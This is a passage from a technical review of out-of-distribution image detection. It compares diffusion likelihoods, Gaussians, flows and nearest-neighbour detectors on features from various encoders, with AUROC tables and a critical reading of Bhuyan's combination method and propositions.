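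Liu and colleagues saw something similar with a model trained on FFHQ, which they used to distinguish 100 celebrity portraits from 100 ImageNet photographs. The checkerboard of 8×8 squares gave an AUROC of 0.991, and masks that hid larger areas did slightly better. The researchers suggest that the fixed structure of faces lets the model fill in a large missing region of a portrait convincingly. When it filled the centre of an ImageNet photograph, it added face-like features.

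A second mechanism concerns the detection score and would operate even if the diffusion model modeled all images equally well. Suppose a detector reduces each image to one number and rejects numbers far from zero. The number has a mean of zero in two datasets, with a standard deviation of 1 in the varied dataset and 0.2 in the narrow one. The AUROC is then 0.13 when the varied dataset is the ID data and 0.87 when the narrow one is, because the narrow dataset lies inside the range of the varied one, while most of the varied dataset lies outside the range of the narrow one.

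DiffPath provides some evidence for this, because it can use the same diffusion model whichever dataset is in-distribution. With a model trained on ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.502 when CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution dataset and CelebA the out-of-distribution dataset, and 0.807 with the two swapped. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the statistics of the two datasets.

With CelebA faces as the OOD data, DUO's AUROC falls as the ID dataset gets broader, from 0.996 with SVHN to 0.872 with CIFAR-10 and 0.544 with CIFAR-100. EigenScore and DDPM-OOD also score highest with SVHN and lowest with CIFAR-100. Bhuyan attributes EigenScore's decline to the richer ID distribution, which raises the posterior covariance of the ID images and so leaves less contrast with OOD images.

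A simpler possible explanation for the fall on faces from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 is that CIFAR-100 models have been trained on faces, since five of the 100 classes are people (baby, boy, girl, man and woman). Textures are a better test of the effect of breadth, because neither dataset has a class for them. All four detectors that Javid and colleagues tested also do worse on textures with CIFAR-100, but DUO's AUROC drops by 0.115, compared with 0.328 on faces. CIFAR-100's breadth may account for some of the decline on faces, and its classes of people for much of the rest.

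Narrow ID data alone do not ensure good detection. With FFHQ faces as ID data, the AUROC on animal faces was 0.818 for GEPC, 0.593 for DiffPath, 0.532 for EigenScore and 0.485 for LMD, compared with 0.999 for DUO. Animal faces are harder to detect than trucks or house numbers because they share much of the layout of human faces, but the denoiser evidently provides the information needed to detect them.

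A direct experiment would train the same model on one, ten and 100 classes from a single dataset, using the same number of images each time and no classes that contain people. If the breadth of the training data is the cause, the AUROC on the same set of faces should fall as the number of classes rises.

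## Benchmark results for density models fitted to learned features

Density models fitted to an encoder's features detect faces and textures almost perfectly in some studies and do much worse in others. The approach is older than diffusion models, and early results varied with the encoder and the in-distribution data.

### Gaussians and normalizing flows

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of a trained classifier. Each class $c$ has its own mean $\mu_c$, and all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For an image $\mathbf{x}$ with feature vector $\mathbf{z}$, the detection score is

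$$M(\mathbf{x})=\max_c\,-(\mathbf{z}-\mu_c)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{z}-\mu_c)$$

The score $M$ is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. This distance gives more weight to directions in which ID features vary little. Because the classes share a covariance, their densities have the same normalising constant, so the log-density of the nearest class is $M/2$ plus a constant. Thresholding the distance is therefore equivalent to thresholding that density.

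The Gaussian assumption has some justification. If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the quadratic terms cancel when two classes are compared, so the class probabilities take exactly the form that a standard classifier's output layer computes. But a classifier can also work well on features that are not Gaussian. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the distance detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.939. The AUROC rose to 0.991 when Lee and colleagues also perturbed the input slightly and combined distances from several layers.

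Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) replaced the Gaussians with a more flexible density, the RealNVP flow described earlier, which saturated on CelebA but not on SVHN. In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) trained Glow on the features of several classifiers and found that two choices mattered a great deal.

The length of a feature vector reflects how confident the classifier is, so a flow fitted to the raw features can assign a low density to a very clear picture of a cat just because its feature vector is unusually long. With ImageNet-1K as in-distribution data and a ResNet-50 encoder, dividing each feature vector by its length raised the AUROC on textures from 0.870 to 0.982.

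The second was to stop training after one pass through the data. In one run with CIFAR-10 as ID data, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.961 after the first epoch and 0.844 after a thousand. Further training raised the likelihood the model assigned to SVHN features as well as to CIFAR-10 features. The AUROC peaked long before the loss on held-out ID images began to rise, so a designer with only ID data would have no signal to stop at the peak.

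Even with both choices, the results were uneven. The AUROC on CelebA was 0.932 with CIFAR-10 as ID data and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Cook and colleagues also fitted flows to the features of 80 ImageNet classifiers. The AUROC on textures was higher for classifiers whose features formed tight clusters by class (correlation 0.72) and lower for those whose features were widely spread (correlation −0.68).

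Diffusion models on features had also reached near-perfect AUROC on textures before Bhuyan's paper. *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) combines features from five stages of an EfficientNet pretrained on ImageNet into a vector of 720 numbers. The detector adds noise to this vector, restores it with a diffusion model and measures the similarity between the original and restored vectors. Its AUROC on textures was 1.000 with either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID data. Because this detector scores images by reconstruction, near-perfect results in representation space do not depend on likelihood.

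### Diffusion likelihood with ImageNet as ID data

Ding and colleagues tested diffusion likelihood on the features of ImageNet-1K, a large and varied ID dataset. They fitted a diffusion model with 12 residual blocks to these features and thresholded the log-likelihood from the probability flow ODE.

The 12 minutes of training mentioned earlier cover 200 epochs. The noising process is a variant of the variance-preserving process with less noise at intermediate times, but Ding and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. They used the same settings for every encoder. Nearest-neighbour detectors, by contrast, require choosing the number of neighbours.

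A second version, ConRDM, uses class information. It requires an encoder that is also a classifier, and gives the classifier's predicted class $c$ to the diffusion network as an extra input, in both training and testing. The detection score becomes $\log p(\mathbf{z}\mid c)$. Bayes' rule shows what this adds:

$$\log p(\mathbf{z}\mid c)=\log p(\mathbf{z})+\log p(c\mid\mathbf{z})-\log p(c)$$

If all 1,000 classes are equally common, the last term is the same for every image, so conditioning adds the log-probability of the predicted class to the ordinary log-likelihood. This log-probability is close to zero for an image that clearly belongs to one class and about −0.69 for one that fits two classes equally well. It cannot fall below −6.9 if the predicted class is the most probable one. With exact densities, conditioning would mildly penalise ambiguous images. Fitted densities may not satisfy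 the identity, so the actual effect can be larger or smaller.

The best encoder was a vision transformer (ViT) trained to classify images from ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset that includes ImageNet-1K's classes. The table gives AUROC, with FPR95 in brackets. OpenImage-O contains varied web photographs, and iNaturalist contains plants and animals.

| OOD data | Without class information | With class information |
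|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.991 (0.044) | 0.995 (0.022) |
| OpenImage-O | 0.960 (0.216) | 0.974 (0.142) |
| Textures | 0.943 (0.252) | 0.954 (0.191) |
| ImageNet-O | 0.914 (0.402) | 0.932 (0.328) |

Both detectors still miss many textures. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images, the label-free detector accepts a quarter of the textures and ConRDM accepts almost a fifth. Textures are harder to detect than iNaturalist's plants and animals, even though they look less like ordinary ImageNet photographs. Ding and colleagues got similar results with self-supervised encoders, with AUROCs on textures ranging from 0.891 to 0.966.

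They also trained many versions of the diffusion model on DINOv2 features, varying the number of layers, learning rate and training length. The versions with higher likelihood on held-out ID features tended to be better detectors. This seems to conflict with Cook and colleagues' finding that longer training made detection worse even while held-out likelihood was still improving. The studies used different density models, encoders and ID datasets, and ImageNet-1K has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, so either trend may be specific to its setting.

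### Three detection scores from one diffusion model

Järve and colleagues used narrower encoders. For each ID dataset, they took OpenOOD's ResNet-18, trained only to classify that dataset. They standardised its 512 features and fitted a variational diffusion model to them. This type of diffusion model is trained by maximising the ELBO and can learn its own noise schedule, though these experiments used a linear one. Training this model for 2,000 epochs took about 200 minutes on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

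The model yields three detection scores. The first is the full log-likelihood from the probability flow ODE, as in the other studies.

The second detection score is the log-density of the endpoint alone, $\log p_T(\mathbf{z}(T))$, without the integral that tracks changes in volume. The endpoint density is a Gaussian centred at zero, so this score depends only on the endpoint's distance from the origin. Järve and colleagues expect the learned score function to be unreliable on OOD features and to move them to less dense parts of the Gaussian. But an OOD endpoint unusually close to the origin would get a higher density than the ID endpoints, so the detection score can misrank images in the same way as the pixel density in the earlier Gaussian example.

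The third, top-$K$ diffusion loss (TKDL), uses the classifier's five most probable classes. It measures the diffusion model's error in predicting the noise in a very noisy copy of the features, conditioned on each class in turn. A softmax of the negative errors gives five weights that sum to 1, and the largest is the detection score. For example, errors of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 give a score of 0.50, and five equal errors give 0.20.

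TKDL comes from a diffusion model, but it measures how clearly one class fits better than the other four, not density. This makes it closer to a classifier's confidence. Errors of 103, 104, 104, 105 and 105 also give 0.50, so features that the model denoises badly under every class can still look in-distribution.

These are the AUROCs:

| ID data | OOD data | Full likelihood | Endpoint likelihood | TKDL |
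|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 0.934 | 0.946 | 0.887 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.933 | 0.939 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.865 | 0.885 | 0.868 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.758 |
| ImageNet-200 | Textures | 0.714 | 0.811 | 0.839 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far-OOD average | 0.638 | 0.711 | 0.857 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near-OOD average | 0.522 | 0.591 | 0.809 |

With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, both likelihoods detect textures better than TKDL and are competitive with the best detectors in OpenOOD, but neither is near-perfect. An AUROC of 0.946 in representation space is about the same as DUO's 0.947 in pixel space. Moving to representation space does not by itself produce the near-perfect results in Bhuyan's paper.

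### The ImageNet-200 failure

When the ID data is ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the full likelihood is close to chance on near-OOD images and has an AUROC of only 0.638 on far-OOD images. TKDL does much better, and other OpenOOD detectors reach 0.939 on far-OOD images with the same encoder. The ResNet-18 features therefore contain enough information to detect most far-OOD images, but the fitted density does not use it.

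Järve and colleagues also fitted a simpler density model, a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance, which ignores correlations between features. On far-OOD images with CIFAR-10 as ID data, it had an AUROC of 0.754, compared with 0.917 and 0.925 for the two diffusion likelihoods. With ImageNet-200 as ID data, the Gaussian reached 0.772 and beat both diffusion likelihoods.

Järve and colleagues suggest that their network was too small for ImageNet-200 or needed longer training, because they used the same design for all three ID datasets. On CIFAR-100, the likelihoods of test images had drifted away from those of training images, which suggests the opposite problem, overfitting. The team did not train a larger model on ImageNet-200, so the cause remains uncertain.

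Class conditioning did not help either. It changed the average AUROCs by at most 0.0011 on the CIFAR datasets and lowered them by 0.022 to 0.040 on ImageNet-200. The small effect on CIFAR is to be expected from Bayes' rule if most in-distribution images clearly belong to one class.

The number of classes alone cannot explain the failure, since Ding and colleagues got much better results with 1,000 classes. Their encoder was trained on a broader collection of images and their diffusion network was also different, so the two studies do not show which difference mattered more.

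### Combining three encoders

Bhuyan fitted two diffusion models for each of three encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and ResNet-50), one to the raw features and one to features standardised with the mean and standard deviation of the ID training data. The six models have 285 million parameters in total.

If the densities were exact, the two models for an encoder would rank images identically, because standardising stretches representation space by the same factor everywhere and so changes every log-likelihood by the same constant. Bhuyan reports a rank correlation of about 0.92 between the two on ID images. The remaining disagreement must come from how each network fits its data or from numerical error.

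EncMin2L, the combined detector, works with p-values. Here a p-value is the share of held-out ID images whose log-likelihood is no higher than that of the test image, so a small p-value is a sign of OOD data. The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the test image's p-value under each of the six models.
2. Take the smaller of the two p-values for each encoder.
3. Recalibrate that minimum by finding the share of held-out ID images whose own minimum is no higher.
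4. Take the smallest of the three recalibrated values.
5. Reject the image if the result is below a threshold $\tau$, set so that the detector rejects 5% of held-out ID images.

Suppose that, of 1,000 held-out images, four have a log-likelihood no higher than the test image's under the standardised CLIP model, and ten do under the raw CLIP model. The p-values are then 0.004 and 0.010. Suppose also that the p-values are 0.30 and 0.42 under the DINOv2 models, and 0.15 and 0.08 under the ResNet-50 models. The smallest p-value is 0.004 for CLIP, 0.30 for DINOv2 and 0.08 for ResNet-50.

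If the two p-values for an encoder were independent, a share $1-(1-m)^2$ of ID images would have a minimum no higher than $m$. Recalibration would therefore give about 0.008, 0.51 and 0.15, the smallest of which is the final value. If the three encoders were also independent, the threshold would solve $1-(1-\tau)^3=0.05$, which gives $\tau\approx 0.017$. The detector would reject the image because its CLIP value is below this threshold, even though the values for the other two encoders are not unusual.

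Taking the smallest p-value is an old method of combining tests, due to Tippett. It suits cases where one test gives a strong signal and the others give none. Bhuyan chose it because each encoder is sensitive to different kinds of shift.

### What the two propositions guarantee

Bhuyan's first proposition justifies the recalibration. If an encoder's two p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, their minimum $m$ has density $2(1-m)$ and mean $\tfrac13$. The minimum is therefore not a p-value itself, so step 3 transforms it to be uniform.

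Under the proposition's assumptions, however, this recalibration cannot change the AUROC. It would be the same increasing function for all three encoders, so the final minimum would rank images in the same order with or without it. Recalibration affects the ranking only if the relationship between the two p-values differs between encoders. In practice the two p-values are highly correlated, so the proposition's formula does not hold exactly. The algorithm does not rely on the formula, because it estimates the recalibration from held-out ID images.

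Bhuyan also describes the final value as approximately uniform on ID data. But the smallest of three independent uniform values has a mean of $\tfrac14$, rather than the $\tfrac12$ of a uniform value, so a threshold of 0.05 would not reject 5% of ID images. The algorithm avoids this problem by setting $\tau$ from held-out images.

The second proposition concerns detection. Let $U_k$ be the recalibrated value for encoder $k$ and $M$ the smallest of them. For any OOD distribution $q$ and any threshold $\tau$,

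$$P_q(M<\tau)\ge\max_k P_q(U_k<\tau)$$

The proof is that $M$ is never larger than any $U_k$, so whenever some $U_k$ is below $\tau$, $M$ is too. Bhuyan concludes that the combined detector has at least the power of the best encoder.

The inequality holds at the same threshold, but a fair comparison needs the same false-alarm rate. At $\tau=0.05$, a single encoder rejects 5% of ID images, but the minimum of three independent values rejects 14.3%. Reducing that rate to 5% requires a threshold of 0.017. The minimum then accepts an OOD image with values of 0.03, 0.40 and 0.60, although the first encoder alone would have rejected it at $\tau=0.05$.

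The combined model, EncMin2L, detects SVHN images less well than the standardised CLIP model alone. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, EncMin2L has an AUROC of 0.951, compared with 0.977 for CLIP. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the figures are 0.806 and 0.903. Removing ResNet-50 from the combination raises EncMin2L's CIFAR-10 figure to 0.963.

In return, when CIFAR-10 is the ID data, the combination has an AUROC of at least 0.94 on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and the corrupted images of CIFAR-10C, while every single-encoder model falls below 0.85 on at least one of the three. This consistency helps a designer who does not know what kind of shift to expect, but the proposition does not guarantee it.

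### Faces and textures

Combining the encoders is unnecessary for detecting faces and textures when CIFAR-10 is the ID data, because each encoder already scores near the maximum on its own. The table also includes two joint models, each a single diffusion model fitted to all 3,328 features. The single-encoder results use standardised features, except for DINOv2 on CIFAR-10, which uses raw features.

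| Model | DTD, CIFAR-10 as ID | CelebA, CIFAR-10 as ID | DTD, CIFAR-100 as ID | CelebA, CIFAR-100 as ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DINOv2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.947 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.983 |
| Joint model, smaller | 0.961 | 1.000 | – | – |
| Joint model, larger | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| EncMin2L | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

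Bhuyan writes that textures are saturated for all of the paper's models, but the smaller joint model is an exception, with an FPR95 of 0.171. The larger joint model receives the same features and reaches an AUROC of 1.000 with a network twice as wide. The support of the ID features does not depend on network size, so the support argument cannot explain the difference. Saturation also requires a density model that fits well enough.

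With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the DINOv2 model accepts 33.6% of the faces at the FPR95 threshold, and the ResNet-50 model accepts 8%. CIFAR-100's classes of people are a more likely cause of the decline in face detection than its breadth, because detection of textures hardly changes. The CLIP model still separates celebrity portraits from CIFAR-100 perfectly, though either their content or their image quality could explain this.

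### A second test on faces

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (May 2026) separately confirm, in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, that faces are easy to detect with broadly pretrained encoders and CIFAR-10 as ID data. They shrank the CelebA images to 32×32, the original size of the CIFAR-10 images, before enlarging them for the encoder, so the faces had no advantage in resolution.

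Their diffusion detector, ReSCOPED, does not use likelihood. It computes the ratio

$$T(\mathbf{z})=\frac{\|\mathbf{s}_\theta(\mathbf{z})\|^2}{-\operatorname{Tr}\nabla\mathbf{s}_\theta(\mathbf{z})}$$

from the learned score function at one low noise level. For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, the score function is $-\mathbf{z}$ and the ratio is $\|\mathbf{z}\|^2/d$, the same quantity as the feature $t$ in the earlier Gaussian example. ReSCOPED estimates the density of $T$ on the ID data and rejects images with unusual values.

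Across DINO, DINOv2, DINOv3 and a supervised ViT, the AUROC on CelebA ranged from 0.985 to 0.999. This result depends partly on OOD data, because Barkley and colleagues chose the noise level by testing how well the detector separated SVHN from CelebA. The same objection does not apply to their other detector, a label-free version of the Mahalanobis distance with one mean and one covariance matrix for all ID features. It reached 0.998 to 1.000. A single Gaussian is therefore enough for near-perfect AUROC on CelebA, without a diffusion model or sharper OOD images.

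The same Gaussian also does well where the diffusion likelihoods of Järve and colleagues failed. With ImageNet-200 as ID data and the largest DINOv3 encoder, its average AUROC on the two near-OOD datasets was 0.887, compared with 0.522 and 0.591 for the diffusion likelihoods on ResNet-18 features. The Gaussian's score is still far below the maximum of 1.

### Which pairings saturate

The next table shows results on faces and textures from five of these studies. For Järve and colleagues, it gives the endpoint likelihood, the better of the two.

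| ID data | Encoder | Density model | Textures | CelebA | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 | Flow | – | 0.932 | Cook and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 0.946 | – | Järve and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | DINOv2 | Diffusion | 1.000 | 1.000 | Bhuyan |
| CIFAR-10 | DINOv2 | One Gaussian | – | 1.000 | Barkley and colleagues |
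| CIFAR-100 | DINOv2 | Diffusion | 0.995 | 0.947 | Bhuyan |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-200 | Diffusion | 0.811 | – | Järve and colleagues |
| ImageNet-1K | DINOv2 | Diffusion | 0.933 | – | Ding and colleagues |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K | Flow | 0.982 | – | Cook and colleagues |

With CIFAR-10 as ID data, AUROC saturates for the broadly pretrained encoders but not for those trained only on CIFAR-10. Broad pretraining is not sufficient for saturation, however, since diffusion likelihood on DINOv2 features has an AUROC on textures of 1.000 with CIFAR-10 as ID data but 0.933 with ImageNet-1K. Saturation therefore depends on the combination of ID data and encoder, and is not a general property of representation space.

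The comparison between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K is not perfectly controlled, because Bhuyan trained different networks from Ding and colleagues and enlarged the small CIFAR-10 images, while ImageNet photographs are already large. None of these studies tested CelebA against ImageNet, so it is unknown whether faces would remain easy to detect with more varied ID data.

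## Comparisons that change only the encoder, the detector or the kind of shift

The studies in the previous section differ in encoder, density model and image preparation, so comparing their results cannot show what causes saturation. Other experiments change one of these and keep the rest fixed. Their results suggest that the encoder is the main cause, although the choice of detector also matters a good deal for images other than faces and textures.

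### The same features with a different detector

A nearest-neighbour detector needs no density model. It stores the feature vectors of the ID training images, and its detection score for a test image is the distance to the $k$-th closest stored vector. Bhuyan ran this detector with $k=50$ on the same three encoders as the diffusion models. These are the AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as ID data:

| Encoder | Detector | CelebA | DTD | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10C |
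|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Diffusion density | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| CLIP | Nearest neighbours | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.921 |
| DINOv2 | Diffusion density | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| DINOv2 | Nearest neighbours | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 |
| ResNet-50 | Diffusion density | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbours | 0.911 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.775 | 0.936 |

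With CLIP and DINOv2, nearest-neighbour distance also saturates on both faces and textures, so saturation there does not depend on a density model.

The result is different for ResNet-50, whose nearest-neighbour detector accepts 67% of the faces at the FPR95 threshold, while the diffusion model accepts almost none. The features contain the information, but plain distance does not use it well. One possible reason is that distance gives every direction equal weight. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 on ID images and another has 0.1. A face that is 1 away from the mean in the second feature is ten standard deviations out, but this adds almost nothing to its distance. A density model can learn that the second feature hardly varies and give such a face a low density.

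On SVHN, however, nearest neighbours beat the density model by 0.110 with DINOv2 and by 0.208 with ResNet-50. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the density model is again better on faces (0.947 against 0.909 with DINOv2, and 0.983 against 0.898 with ResNet-50) and worse on SVHN (0.642 against 0.881, and 0.519 against 0.770).

Ding and colleagues made a similar comparison with ImageNet-1K as ID data. They added a third label-free detector, Residual, which finds the directions in which ID features vary least and measures how far a test image's feature vector extends along them. The table gives the AUROC averaged over OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. All the encoders except MAE, DINO and DINOv2 were trained to classify images.

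| Encoder | Type | Nearest neighbours | Residual | Diffusion density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Transformer | 0.666 | 0.655 | 0.638 |
| DINO | Transformer | 0.873 | 0.900 | 0.872 |
| DINOv2 | Transformer | 0.931 | 0.922 | 0.932 |
| ViT | Transformer | 0.925 | 0.929 | 0.952 |
| Swin | Transformer | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.916 |
| DeiT | Transformer | 0.855 | 0.842 | 0.829 |
| RepVGG | Convolutional | 0.878 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
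| ResNet-50d | Convolutional | 0.897 | 0.870 | 0.832 |
| BiT | Convolutional | 0.852 | 0.841 | 0.817 |

The diffusion density is the best of the three detectors on two encoders and the worst on the other seven. Its clearest win is on ViT, the encoder Ding and colleagues use for their main results, where it beats Residual by an average of 2.25 percentage points. They report the lead as 4.11 points, but that is the gap on OpenImage-O alone.

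They suggest that the convolutional encoders do worse because their feature vectors are longer (2,048 to 2,560 numbers) and may need a larger diffusion network. Length cannot be the whole reason, because the diffusion density comes last with DeiT too, which has 768 features, the same number as ViT.

The best and worst encoders differ by 0.27 to 0.31, depending on the detector, while the best and worst detectors differ by at most 0.065 for any one encoder.

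### Simpler densities on the same features

Järve and colleagues kept the ResNet-18 features fixed and replaced the diffusion model with three simpler density estimates. These were the diagonal Gaussian described earlier, a mixture of 20 to 50 such Gaussians, and a kernel density estimate. The kernel estimate places a small Gaussian of width $h$ on each of the $n$ training vectors and averages them:

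$$\hat p(\mathbf{z})=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}N(\mathbf{z};\,\mathbf{z}_i,\,h^2I)$$

| Density estimate | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, full likelihood | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.762 | 0.794 |
| Diffusion, endpoint likelihood | 0.894 | 0.925 | 0.759 | 0.781 |
| One Gaussian | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.705 | 0.672 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.629 | 0.648 | 0.636 | 0.751 |
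| Kernel estimate | 0.596 | 0.608 | 0.553 | 0.553 |

Järve and colleagues conclude that better density estimators are better at detecting out-of-distribution images, except on ImageNet-200. The table supports this when diffusion is compared with the other estimators, but not when the simple estimators are compared with each other. A mixture of 30 Gaussians can represent a single Gaussian, so it should fit CIFAR-10 features at least as well, yet it is worse at detection.

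The kernel estimate's far-OOD AUROC of 0.608 is also odd because OpenOOD's nearest-neighbour detector reaches 0.930 on the same encoder, and the two methods should give similar rankings. With 512 features, the distances between vectors are probably much larger than the kernel width of 0.1 that the team used for CIFAR-10. The closest training vector then dominates the sum, and the kernel estimate ranks images almost exactly by distance to their nearest neighbour. However, the nearest-neighbour detector normally divides each feature vector by its length first. Cook and colleagues found that this step made a large difference for flows, so it may explain much of the gap here too.

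Ding and colleagues found a link between higher held-out likelihood and better detection among versions of one diffusion model on one encoder, DINOv2. This link can help a designer tune the density model but not choose an encoder, because likelihoods from different encoders are not comparable. For example, multiplying all 768 features by ten lowers every log-likelihood by about 1,768 nats but leaves the ranking of images unchanged.

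### Features from encoders trained only on CIFAR

Changing the detector does not produce saturation on the CIFAR-10 features of Järve and colleagues. They report AUROCs from 0.775 to 0.952 on textures for nine detectors, including three of their own. The best is ViM, which combines Residual with the classifier's outputs.

Bhuyan tested faces with three detectors that use class information from a ResNet-50 trained on the ID classes. The first, maximum softmax probability, is the classifier's confidence in its top class. The second, the energy score, combines all the class outputs into one number that is usually higher for familiar images. The third is the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance of Lee and colleagues.

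| Detector | CelebA, CIFAR-10 as ID | CelebA, CIFAR-100 as ID | DTD, CIFAR-10 as ID | DTD, CIFAR-100 as ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.856 | 0.632 | 0.899 | 0.719 |
| Energy | 0.809 | 0.451 | 0.849 | 0.764 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.772 | 0.282 | 0.957 | 0.897 |

The Mahalanobis distance amounts to a Gaussian density on features, so the AUROC of 0.772 comes from a density model in representation space. Several pixel-space detectors score higher, which contradicts Bhuyan's claim that modelling the ID distribution in representation space is what closes the gap on faces.

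An AUROC of 0.282 means that most faces lie closer to a CIFAR-100 class mean than typical CIFAR-100 test images do. Bhuyan attributes this to the 100 class-conditional Gaussians fragmenting the model, but in Lee and colleagues' method all classes share one covariance matrix, so extra classes add only extra means. CIFAR-100's classes of people are again a simpler explanation, because a portrait may lie near the mean for "woman".

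These detectors differ from the saturated ones in both the encoder's training and the detection method. Results from four studies help to separate the effects of these two differences. The table gives the AUROC on CelebA with CIFAR-10 as ID data.

| Density model | Encoder trained on CIFAR-10 | Broadly pretrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.772 | 0.998–1.000 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.932 | 0.9999 |

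The Gaussian figures come from Bhuyan and Barkley and colleagues, and the flow figures come from Cook and colleagues and from Kirichenko and colleagues. Broad pretraining is associated with saturation for both types of density model. The comparison is imperfect because the encoders differ in architecture and only the 0.772 comes from a model with a separate mean for each class. A cleaner test would fit the same density model to features from two ResNet-50s, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on ImageNet.

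### The same detector with a different encoder

The experiments of Ding and colleagues come closer to a controlled test of the encoder. MAE and DINO share an architecture, a feature count and a set of training images, and differ mainly in the training task (reconstructing hidden pixels for MAE, matching crops of a picture for DINO). These are the AUROCs of the diffusion density with ImageNet-1K as ID data:

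| OOD data | MAE | DINO | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.414 | 0.867 | 0.993 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.582 | 0.857 | 0.941 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.664 | 0.798 | 0.860 |
| Textures | 0.891 | 0.966 | 0.933 |

Changing the encoder's training task from MAE's to DINO's more than doubles the AUROC on iNaturalist's images of plants and animals. With MAE features, the diffusion model ranks most of these images as more typical than ImageNet's own. The other detectors also do no better than chance on MAE features (0.480 for nearest neighbours and 0.425 for Residual), so the diffusion model is not the cause of the low AUROC.

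The differences between encoders are much smaller on textures. MAE's good result there is unsurprising, because an encoder that reconstructs pixels has to represent surface patterns. A texture-only benchmark would not show how poor MAE's features are for other OOD data. It would also rank DINO above DINOv2, the reverse of their order on the other three datasets.

#### Tumour detection

For their tumour test, Ding and colleagues used PatchCamelyon, a dataset of small image patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and treated the tumour-free patches as ID data. All three encoders were trained without labels, Uni and Pathology-SSL on tissue images and DINO on ordinary photographs.

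| Encoder | Nearest neighbours | Residual | Diffusion density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uni | 0.884 | 0.891 | 0.894 |
| Pathology-SSL | 0.853 | 0.758 | 0.815 |
| DINO | 0.608 | 0.611 | 0.613 |

With DINO features, the diffusion detector accepts 97% of the tumour patches at the FPR95 threshold, which makes it almost useless. With Uni features, it accepts 45%. Network size does not explain the difference, because although Uni is larger than DINO, Pathology-SSL is smaller than DINO and still does far better. The result depends on whether the encoder was trained on images that show the relevant differences. DINO was trained on varied photographs, but that training did little to make it represent the difference between healthy and cancerous tissue.

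#### More pretraining data

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, tested many transformers with ImageNet-1K as ID data. In four families, they compared an encoder fine-tuned directly on ImageNet-1K with one that first trained on a larger set of ImageNet images. These are the FPR95 values, averaged over five OOD datasets:

| Family | Detector | Without the larger set | With the larger set |
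|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Mahalanobis | 0.457 | 0.357 |
| DeiT3 | Mahalanobis | 0.433 | 0.376 |
| CLIP | Mahalanobis | 0.402 | 0.335 |
| EVA02 | Mahalanobis | 0.376 | 0.408 |
| ViT | Nearest neighbours | 0.500 | 0.477 |
| DeiT3 | Nearest neighbours | 0.475 | 0.370 |
| CLIP | Nearest neighbours | 0.411 | 0.325 |
| EVA02 | Nearest neighbours | 0.406 | 0.423 |

The larger pretraining set improves detection in three encoder families and slightly worsens it in the fourth, whichever detector is used. The best encoder in this comparison, a large ViT, still has an FPR95 of 0.253 with the Mahalanobis distance. All of these encoders were trained on ImageNet-1K's classes, so even training on the ID classes does not make detection near-perfect.

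#### Larger and newer encoders

Barkley and colleagues asked whether the choice of detector still matters as encoders improve. They compared their two detectors, the single-Gaussian Mahalanobis distance and ReSCOPED. For the difficult near-OOD test with ImageNet-200 as ID data, these are the average AUROCs with three sizes of DINOv3:

| DINOv3 size | Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.707 | 0.614 |
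| Base | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| Large | 0.887 | 0.882 |

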